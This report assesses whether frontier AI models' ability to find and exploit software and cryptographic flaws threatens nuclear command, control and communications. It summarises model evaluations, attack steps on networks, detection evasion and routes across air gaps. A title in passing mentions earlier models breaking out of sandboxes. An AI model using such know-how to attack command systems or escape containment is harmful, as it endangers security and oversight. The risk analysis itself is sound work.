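# Frontier AI cyber capabilities and the security of nuclear command, control and communications

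## What nuclear command, control and communications systems do

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts, communication links, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders to its forces. Nuclear deterrence depends on NC3 because a government that threatens to retaliate must still be able to give the order after an attack has begun, and its adversaries must believe that it can. Much of the equipment that would carry the order runs on software, and general-purpose AI models built for civilian customers can now find and exploit software flaws with little human help. One nuclear power might therefore use such a model to attack another's command system. A government might also fear that a rival could do this, whether or not the fear is correct.

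Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) count nine states with nuclear weapons and fourteen with NC3 systems; the other five are presumably the NATO members that host American bombs. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the American and Russian systems as vast Cold War networks, each serving a single decision-maker, and China's as simpler and free of old hardware. India and Pakistan concentrate their command hubs near their political centres, which raises the concern that a single failure could disable a country's whole system.

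The American system is the best documented in public. According to Cortino and Murphy's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026), it grew piece by piece from the radar lines of the 1950s and had its last significant upgrade in the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that it comprises 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. The Congressional Budget Office expects maintaining and modernising it to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

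American doctrine distinguishes the president's authority over nuclear operations from the means of exercising it, and only the means are NC3. People often conflate the two, as Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions:

- **Situation monitoring:** collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces and about events that might matter.
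- **Planning:** preparing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
- **Decision-making:** reviewing the situation and consulting when leaders consider nuclear use.
- **Force direction:** putting into effect a decision to launch, stop or disable weapons, and preventing unauthorised use.
- **Force management:** assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces so that they can carry out an order.

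### From a sensor to a launch crew

Land-based missiles fired from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). If the president wants to respond before the warheads land, every step below must be completed within that time.

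Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and pass it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which runs warning for the United States and Canada; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Signal-processing programs search the sensor data for patterns, and the system automatically generates an alert if a heat signature or flight path crosses a preset threshold. Other programs then calculate each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, and compare the tracks with intelligence databases to check whether the alarm is genuine. This account comes from Saltini and colleagues, who inferred parts of it from open sources because so much of the system is classified.

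Next, radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect the missiles about ten minutes after launch, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch procedure. The warning system compares radar and infrared satellite data, a practice called "dual phenomenology". The two sources are independent and work on different physical principles, so a fault that makes a satellite falsely detect a launch should not make a radar detect one too. The commander of NORAD then judges whether the information is valid, so the assessment of an attack on North America is partly a human judgment about the computers' output.

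The sources disagree slightly on how strict the two-sensor rule is. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Knight-Boyle writes that the president could hear of a possible attack within minutes of launch and could order a response before the ground radars had provided any data. The two accounts may describe different kinds of alert, but a single bad data source could do harm more easily under the second.

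If the warning looks credible, officers convene an emergency conference by secure line and bring in increasingly senior people, and finally the president. The call becomes a formal decision conference when the discussion turns to nuclear options. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on a set of prepared strike plans. Some analysts estimate that the president has less than ten minutes to absorb this information and decide. The president could also choose to wait, since submarines at sea might survive the attack and fire later.

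To order a launch, the president reads out a code from a card, which only proves the president's identity. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Software helps compose the message, and Knight-Boyle estimates that the centre could send it within a minute. The message travels simultaneously over land lines, satellites, relay aircraft and very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater far enough to reach a submerged submarine. If an attack destroys the fixed command centres, aircraft take over their work, and one type of aircraft can launch land-based missiles itself.

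The crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message. In a missile field, the officers enter the number of the strike plan into their launch computers, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the set time. The missiles can leave about two minutes after the order arrives. A submarine takes about fifteen minutes to launch its missiles, and the process reportedly requires four people. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

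People judge the warning, choose the response, check the codes and turn the keys, but at each of these decisive steps they act on information that a computer has shown or sent them. Strategic Command plans to add AI to this flow of information while keeping a human "in the loop". Many of the sensors and links also serve conventional forces, an overlap that strategists call entanglement.

### Always and never

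Military planners use the words *always* and *never* to sum up what they want from the system. Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, whatever the conditions, and must never work otherwise, whether because of an accident, theft or an unauthorized order.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) explains that deterrence requires weapons that "always" work when ordered and are "never" used otherwise. A threat is hollow if the weapons may not fire, and it gives the other side little reason to behave if they may fire anyway. Yet measures that serve one requirement tend to weaken the other. Weapons that can be launched immediately, or that a machine can trigger, are more likely to go off by mistake. Separating weapons from the command network and adding safeguards gives an enemy a better chance of destroying or disabling them before anyone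 can use them. A state could also arrange for retaliation without a live order, which strengthens "always" but clearly weakens "never".

The procedure in an American missile field is a compromise of this kind. Five two-person crews control a squadron of 50 missiles. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough. This threshold serves "never" because one rogue crew cannot fire the squadron alone, and "always" because the missiles can still be launched if three of the five crews are dead, cut off or unwilling. Requiring four votes would make an unauthorised launch harder, but it would also let an attacker block an authorised one by silencing two crews.

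A cyberattacker could defeat "always" by blocking a genuine order, or threaten "never" by forging an order or the warning that prompts one. Knight-Boyle considers the chance of a launch without any presidential order extremely low, given the locks, the codes and the rule that several people must act together. She is more worried about a president who acts on a mistaken warning. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and told the whole state that a missile was on its way. It took 38 minutes to correct the message on people's phones. The military had detected nothing and the alert never entered the nuclear chain, so the case is little evidence about NC3 itself. Knight-Boyle asks whether people would have assumed, during a crisis with a nuclear adversary, that the alert was a mistake or a cyberattack on the warning system.

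### Second-strike capability and strategic stability

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Strategic stability* is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. Second-strike capability contributes greatly to strategic stability because, if both sides can retaliate whatever happens, neither gains by starting a war and neither needs to hurry in a crisis.

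A state's confidence in its ability to retaliate matters as much as its hardware. Shanahan considers a case in which AI lets a state reliably track its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the hardest weapons to destroy. The rival would lose faith in its ability to retaliate, and the incentives for a pre-emptive strike would grow. Both states can have these incentives, because the one with the new advantage may be tempted to use it and the one that feels exposed may want to fire while it still can.

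There are three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker can destroy the weapons before they launch, cut the command system so that no order reaches them, or intercept the missiles on their way. American planners have a formula that covers two of these. The Department of Defense calculates the probability that a weapon arrives at its target as

probability of arrival = reliability × survival before launch × penetration of defences

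With invented values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the result is about 0.49, so a force of 100 weapons would deliver about 49. Destroying weapons lowers the second factor, and missile defence lowers the third. The formula has no factor for the chance that a valid order reaches the crew, which amounts to treating it as certain.

Suppose that all 100 weapons depend on one order, which has an even chance of getting through. The expected number of arrivals falls to about 24, but the actual number would be about 49 if the order arrives and zero if it fails. The example exaggerates the danger, because real networks have many routes to avoid this kind of failure. It does show that an attack on command could stop every weapon at once, whereas an enemy attacking the weapons themselves has to find and destroy them one at a time. This is why the Department of Defense calls the deterrent "only as effective as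 the command and control network" behind it. Command is also the target that software flaws put most directly at risk, and the rest of this report focuses on it.

### Flaws, exploits and frontier models

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, hardware or cryptography that an attacker could use. For example, a program may accept a message longer than it has room for, which lets the sender overwrite part of its memory. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to those who could repair it, so called because they have had zero days to do so. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability to produce an effect, such as stopping a program or taking control of it. Finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate tasks, and many flaws never yield an exploit that works on a real system.

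A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The skill that lets such a model find a flaw in a customer's software can also help someone break into other people's software.

The older parts of the American system had little exposure to attacks of this kind because they were not connected to the internet. The Department of Defense expects the risk to grow as it moves NC3 to internet protocols, though this does not prove that an outsider could get in. Lindsay takes the danger seriously but also stresses how hard it would be to gain remote access to a nuclear command network and control it covertly. He wrote this in 2019, before frontier models could do any of that work.

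### The worry since 1983

On 4 June 1983, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into NORAD's computer, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a world war. At a White House meeting four days later, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* tells the story with excerpts from a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. After fifteen months of studies and meetings, Reagan signed a directive in September 1984 on the security of government telecommunications and computers. By Kaplan's account, it was the first directive from any White House to address what is now called cyber warfare.

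Specialists already knew about the danger. Willis Ware, a computer scientist who advised the film's writers, had warned the Pentagon about intruders for years with little effect. The episode does not prove that anyone could have broken into the nuclear command system in 1983, because Vessey's aides had asked about the military's most sensitive computers in general, and the directive covered far more than nuclear forces.

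During the Cold War, the United States also prepared to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces, through a programme code-named Canopy Wing that combined electronic warfare and information operations. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage, and Lindsay quotes one recollection that it sent "ice-cold shivers" down their spines. No war ever tested whether it would have worked, but the officials feared it anyway. AI models now raise the questions of whether a rival's models could disable a nuclear command system, and whether they could make its owner believe so even if they could not.

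## What frontier models can find and exploit in software and cryptography

Until early 2026, frontier models were much better at finding flaws in software than at exploiting them. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, can do both. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers.

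### How a model searches for flaws

*Automated vulnerability discovery* is the finding and confirming of vulnerabilities by an AI system with little human help. The method that Carlini and colleagues used is fairly simple. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine with no internet connection, and asked the model in one paragraph to find a vulnerability. The work then goes roughly as follows:

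1. The model ranks every file in the program from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' identities might get a 5.
2. Separate copies of the model each take one file, starting with the most promising. Each copy reads the code and proposes a flaw that might exist.
3. The copy runs the program to test its guess, often with extra debugging code, and keeps, revises or drops the guess depending on what happens.
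4. If the flaw is real, the copy writes a report with an input that triggers it. If the researchers have asked for an exploit, it tries to build one.
5. Another copy reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and serious enough to matter.

The third step makes the results trustworthy. For memory errors, a standard tool detects whenever a program accesses memory it should not, so a false guess fails at once. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the browser, and all of them were real.

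Logic flaws are harder to confirm than memory errors. A login function can let in the wrong person without misusing memory, so no tool flags it, and the model has to work out what the function is for and notice that the code does something else. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview does this reliably, though they have no automatic check as good as the one for memory errors. Software that authenticates military orders could also contain such flaws.

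The older automatic method, fuzzing, feeds a program millions of random inputs and waits for a crash. It works well but misses flaws that need an unlikely input. FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had a flaw that appeared only if a video frame contained 65,536 slices, when real videos use a handful. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it for 16 years. Mythos Preview found it by reading the code, where one counter could hold larger numbers than the table that stored them. The flaw was not very dangerous, and the researchers doubted that anyone could build a working exploit from it.

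Human experts contracted by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Based on these results, the company estimated that the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws, though its staff had not yet confirmed each one.

### Why ordinary programming skill carries over

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. This is plausible because attackers need the same skills programmers use to fix bugs: working out what the code should do, finding an input that makes it do something else, and testing an explanation for the fault. Building an exploit takes more programming, much of it tedious, such as assembling small fragments of existing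 code, checking where things sit in memory and trying again when the program crashes. A model can repeat such work with little human effort, so Carlini and colleagues expect defences that merely make an attack laborious to lose much of their value, and defences that impose a hard barrier to hold up better.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, provides some independent evidence. It estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest computer-security tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI reported in May 2026, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that this time had doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Results from the research group METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months for ordinary software engineering. One would expect similar rates if both skills had the same source,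 but developers may also have been training models for security work.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend by a wide margin. The institute could not measure the margin because both models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

### The decades-old flaws

Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls and routers. The flaw was in the code that tracks which pieces of a transmission have arrived. The code checked the end of a range of data but not its beginning, so an attacker could supply a starting number far enough out of range to overflow the computer's arithmetic. The number then counted as both too low and too high, which made the program try to write to an address that did not exist and crashed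 the machine.

The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it repeatedly, but not take it over. Anthropic ran the search a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen other flaws. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total better reflects what the discovery cost.

A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was more serious. Its network file-sharing code copied an incoming message into a space too small for it. Mythos Preview found the flaw and, after several hours of scanning, wrote an exploit that let an outsider take complete control of the server without logging in. No one helped the model after the first request. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

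The FreeBSD exploit also depended on some luck. Operating systems normally place a marker in memory that reveals this kind of overflow, but the vulnerable function happened to lack one. Many systems also load their core at a random address so that an attacker doesn't know where to aim, but FreeBSD does not. Carlini and colleagues admit that they might have judged the flaw unusable if they had only read the code.

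Linux withstood remote attack better. The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including a good number that an outsider could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not exploited any of them remotely, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did gain full control nearly a dozen times when starting as an ordinary user already on the machine, by chaining two, three or four flaws. One flaw might reveal where something sits in memory, and another might allow the attacker to change it.

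Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 Linux flaws that developers had already made public and, in most cases, patched. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. This puts organisations that install patches slowly at risk, since a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

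### What the 72.4% figure measured

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the document that reports its safety tests, gives a 72.4% success rate in exploiting Firefox 147. This figure does not measure the share of all programs the model can break into, or even the share of Firefox's flaws it can exploit.

Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, so the model did not have to find any flaws in this test. It had five attempts per category, or 250 in all. To succeed, it had to read a secret file and copy it to another directory, which requires running code of the attacker's choice. It succeeded 181 times (72.4%). Opus 4.6 had done the same twice in several hundred attempts.

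Almost every success relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview could examine all the crashes, and it kept returning to those two whichever category it started from. When Anthropic removed them and reran the test, the model still did better than its predecessors, and it exploited four distinct bugs across both versions of the test. The high success rate therefore mostly reflects how reliably the model recognises a promising flaw and exploits it.

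The engine also ran without the browser's *sandbox*, a barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. An attacker would need a second exploit to get through it on an ordinary installation. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that some of the bugs Mozilla found with the model are sandbox escapes, which are useful only to an attacker who has already taken over the process inside the sandbox. But Carlini and colleagues built at least one complete chain of exploits with the model's help, in which visiting a web page was enough to let an attacker write to the core of the operating system.

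*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on two tests from university researchers. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and leaves the engine's internal sandbox switched on. The model gained full control of the engine in 21 of the 41 cases. ExploitGym covers 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source projects. With a two-hour limit and some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, or about 17%, while Opus 4.6 did so in 15 cases. Both tests give the model a known flaw, so they measure how well it can exploit flaws but not how well it can find them.

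### Attacks on whole networks

An intruder seldom reaches their target inside an organisation with one exploit. They usually have to move from one computer to the next, collect passwords and find the machine they want. AISI tests whether models can do this on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. A full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

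The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but the first version of Mythos Preview could not finish it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack that equipment. A newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May 2026 and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. It was the same model under the same name, and outsiders would have had no new release to alert them to the change.

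These networks were easy targets because the model started with access, nobody was defending them, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but made no claim about whether it could attack well-defended ones.

AISI has since built harder ranges. On 2 December 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten the hardest one yet.

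### Tests on real products

Irregular, a company that tests the offensive skills of AI models, uses current commercial software and hardware as they are in its FrontierCyber suite, whereas simulated networks contain flaws planted for the model to find. The model receives an objective, such as gaining control of a device, and nobody knows in advance whether it can be achieved. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study done with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra met 86 of 226 objectives, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Its higher success rate on hard tasks than on medium ones suggests that people are not very good at predicting which tasks will be difficult for a model. Neither model solved any task in the highest category, Elite.

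GPT-6 Astra discovered several zero-days, including one in a widely used database that let an attacker on the same network run commands on the server. But Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one whose owner has applied every available protection.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) seems to contradict this. The company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. One way for a model to qualify is to find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. In expert-led assessments, Astra built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

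The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened", and a model may well get further when experts choose the targets and steer the assessment. Testers can also download a browser and attack it in private, with all its defences on, as often as necessary. Together, the results suggest that the best models of late 2026 can break some well-protected consumer products, at least under favourable conditions. Neither study tested a military system.

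Memorization may inflate some scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the flaws in that benchmark are public, so its training data may have included explanations of them. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that became known between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score fell to 39% on this set. The new flaws may be harder, which would explain some of the drop. But during the same test, Astra also discovered two zero-days, which it cannot have memorized, and used them in an exploit.

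Anthropic's models have also continued to improve. Claude Mythos 5.2, the version from November, is better than its predecessor at finding flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

### HAWK and the codes that authenticate nuclear orders

The flaws described so far are programming mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme, which would be present even in a perfect implementation.

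The scheme, HAWK, produces *digital signatures*. The sender signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who sent it and that nobody has altered it. A large quantum computer could forge many of the signatures in use today, so the American standards agency NIST has been choosing replacements, and HAWK was a candidate. Its security rests on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The public key is a complicated description of the lattice and the private key is a simple one, and computing the private key from the public key should be infeasible.

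Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a lattice-based scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, with usage costs of about $100,000. The attack exploits a symmetry in the lattice that earlier attacks had ignored.

Halving the key strength does far more damage than halving the work. A key has a strength of *n* bits if breaking it takes about 2ⁿ steps, so an attack that halves *n* reduces the work to its square root:

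2ⁿ → 2ⁿᐟ² = √(2ⁿ)

For a 128-bit key, the number of steps falls from about 3 × 10³⁸ to about 2 × 10¹⁹. No conceivable computer could complete the first number of steps, but a rich state might manage the second.

Anthropic also published code that recovers a private key, but only for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme. The Hacker News (2026) gives the code's expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. No product was at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK. Leiden University, which employs some of the designers, describes it as experimental in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

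A second result concerned AES, the cipher that protects most of the world's encrypted data. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's security margin. Mythos Preview made an existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. That reduces the strength of the weakened cipher by at most about ten bits, since 800 is a little under 2¹⁰. The attack does not apply to full ten-round AES.

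Governments keep the cryptography that protects nuclear orders secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resembles HAWK. The attack on HAWK began from a complete public description of the scheme, which an outsider would not normally have for a military one. Part of the American procedure appears to work quite differently. If the codes on a launch crew's sealed card are random and used only once, they have no mathematical structure to attack. An adversary would have to steal the card, or deceive the people or machines that check the codes.

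The result weakens one common reason for trusting a cipher, which is that experts have studied it for years without finding a flaw. This applies also to secret ciphers, which fewer people have been able to study. The result also matters for the equipment that handles orders. Modern networks use digital signatures to check, for instance, that a software update comes from the right supplier, and a command network moving to internet technology presumably will too. An attacker who could forge that signature might be able to tamper with the equipment through a fake update, without needing to forge an order.

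Mistakes in cryptographic programs are probably the more immediate risk. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found errors in several of the world's most popular cryptography libraries, and that some of these errors would let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages. The underlying mathematics was sound. A military system could use an excellent secret cipher and still have such a flaw in the program that implements it.

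### How far behind the open-weight models are

Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. A developer loses this control when it releases an *open-weight* model, because it publishes the numbers that make up the model and anyone can download, run and modify it. A government could run such a model on its own computers for any purpose without the developer knowing, and nobody can recall it.

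Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure came from short tasks that test a single skill, and the higher one from attacks on simulated networks. The research group Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The estimates overlap, and their differences are small given the crude method, which is to find the older closed model that an open one matches and count the months between their releases.

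In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Anthropic's model. The two performed about equally on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than its earlier ones. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot had published the weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier had broadly held, while the capability available to everyone had risen.

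Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. AISI calculated that a full attempt at a cyber range would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 at list prices, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was clearly weaker, so an attacker could not simply use it instead. Still, price is unlikely to stop any nuclear-armed state.

### What the tests leave out

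The search method depends on having code to read and a running copy of the program to test guesses against, and someone attacking a nuclear command system would usually have neither.

If an attacker has the finished program, keeping its source code secret offers less protection than it might seem. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview commercial programs without their source code, and the model reconstructed a plausible version of the source and searched it for vulnerabilities. It found ways to crash servers remotely and take full control of smartphones. Anyone can buy these products, but the software of a missile warning centre is not for sale, so an attacker would have to steal a copy first. If a command system contains commercial components, the attacker could study those without access to the system.

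Nearly all the published results concern browsers, phones, servers and common operating systems, which are covered extensively in models' training data. Some nuclear systems, by contrast, run on decades-old or purpose-built equipment with little public documentation. A model might still reason about this equipment, but without a working copy it could not tell a real flaw from a mistaken guess. The closest test of this is the Cooling Tower range, which includes simulated industrial equipment, though it is not a close match.

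Most of the network tests also skip the hardest part of attacking an isolated network, which is getting in. AISI's ranges start the model inside the network. To reach a system with no internet connection, an attacker would need an insider, a compromised supplier or a device that somebody carries in, and an exploit does not provide any of these.

There is little evidence on how models perform against alert defenders. AISI's newer ranges have stronger protections, but the older ones, which supply most of the published numbers, had no defenders. Irregular separately tests whether a model can avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on this test, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%, although its other scores rose sharply. If an intrusion took five steps, each with an independent 52% chance of going unnoticed, the whole intrusion would go unnoticed about 4% of the time (0.52⁵). This is only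 an illustration, because real steps are neither independent nor equally risky.

Failure has almost no consequences in a laboratory. Anthropic could search OpenBSD a thousand times because no defender was watching, but an intruder in a live command network might get one attempt before the owner noticed and closed the hole. Exploits that work every time are therefore valuable. Cheng and colleagues describe one that Mythos Preview wrote for a V8 flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but the model had a copy of V8 to practise on.

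## From a software flaw to a failure of nuclear command

An attacker who wanted to stop a government from ordering retaliation would need much more than a working exploit. It would have to meet six conditions at once, and better AI models help with some of them far more than with others:

1. The attacker knows what the system consists of and how the parts fit together. Models help a little.
2. It can reach the equipment, or something that will later connect to the equipment. Models help a little, mainly by making suppliers easier to break into.
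3. The equipment contains a flaw that the attacker can use. Models help a lot.
4. The exploit works the first time. Models help a lot if the attacker has a copy of the system to practise on, and only a little if it does not.
5. The intrusion stays hidden until the attacker needs it. Models have helped little so far.
6. The attack disables enough channels at once, for long enough. Models help a little, because this depends mostly on how the defender built the network.

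Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six conditions has an even chance of holding, independently of the others. All six would then hold about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). A model that always found a flaw and always wrote a working exploit would raise this to about 6% (0.5⁴), the most that progress on those two tasks could achieve. In reality the conditions depend on one another, because an attacker who knows the system well will find everything else easier.

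### Knowing the system and getting in

A model can only read documents that an intelligence agency has already obtained. These would probably be fragments at first, such as old manuals, budget papers and intercepted messages, which a model could sort through much faster than human analysts. If the agency had also obtained a copy of a program, a model could reconstruct much of its source code, as Mythos Preview has done with commercial software. But nobody outside the system could be sure that the agency's resulting understanding of it was right.

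Old machines are probably less protected by their obscurity than they used to be. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* describes missile bases that still used eight-inch floppy disks, and credits the hardwired machines with almost the maximum possible security. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, disputes the idea that old equipment is safe because it is old. She notes that the first ransomware spread by floppy disk in 1989, and that a new device connected to an old network can give an intruder a way in. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that AI has made progress against another kind of specialised machinery.

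Modernisation will replace some of the old equipment with commercial products, which an attacker can buy and study. Borja adds that companies often design, make and assemble computer parts in different countries, and that a malicious feature built into a part is almost impossible to find afterwards.

People can carry malicious code across an *air gap*, the absence of any connection to the internet. In 2008 a worm called agent.btz was found on secret and top-secret American military networks, probably because an authorised user had plugged in an infected USB drive. Heeley's *Can You Hack a Nuke?* recounts how somebody carried Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, into the enrichment plant. An AI model cannot physically carry code into a facility, but it might help to find a person who would. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that a state could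 use AI to identify disgruntled former employees of defence contractors.

Models probably help most with access when the attacker goes through a supplier, because many suppliers run ordinary company networks. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. The customers who installed it included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. The hackers stole information for months before anyone noticed, but Heeley does not suggest that they reached a weapon or a command network.

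Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reports a past weakness in US nuclear command in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), Asharq Al-Awsat's reprint of his New York Times article. He writes that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon discovered that hackers could have taken control of a radio transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then told its crews never to accept an unexpected order unless a second source confirmed it. The account depends on Blair's report of his interviews with military officials.

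### Working the first time and staying hidden

Finding a flaw may have been the easiest of the six conditions even before frontier models. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, described tests in which people took control of new weapon systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of weak password management and unencrypted communications. According to Borja, the auditors confirmed that they had included nuclear weapon systems but did not say which systems had which faults. If flaws were this common, attackers were not held back by a shortage of them. Models would make more difference where an attacker needed a good flaw in each of several well-built systems that had to fail together.

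Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command. In a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why such an operation would be difficult. Nuclear command networks are probably among a state's best protected, with several backups. An intruder who stays inside one risks discovery and retaliation. An attacker also cannot rehearse on the real target, because the rehearsal might look like the start of a first strike, and an untested attack is harder to make reliable.

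The attacker would therefore have to practise on a replica, whose accuracy would be limited by what the attacker knew about the original system. A stronger model could build a better replica from the same partial information, but the attacker would still have to guess at the missing details and would learn which guesses were wrong only during the real attack.

Nobody knows when a crisis will come, so the attacker would probably have to break in during peacetime and stay hidden, perhaps for years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the defender has a 1% chance of noticing an intrusion in any given week. The chance that the intrusion is still secret after two years is about 35% (0.99¹⁰⁴). If the plan requires separate intrusions into four systems, the chance that all four are still secret is only about 1.5%. At that rate, detection would ruin most plans of this kind, even though 1% a week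 sounds very low.

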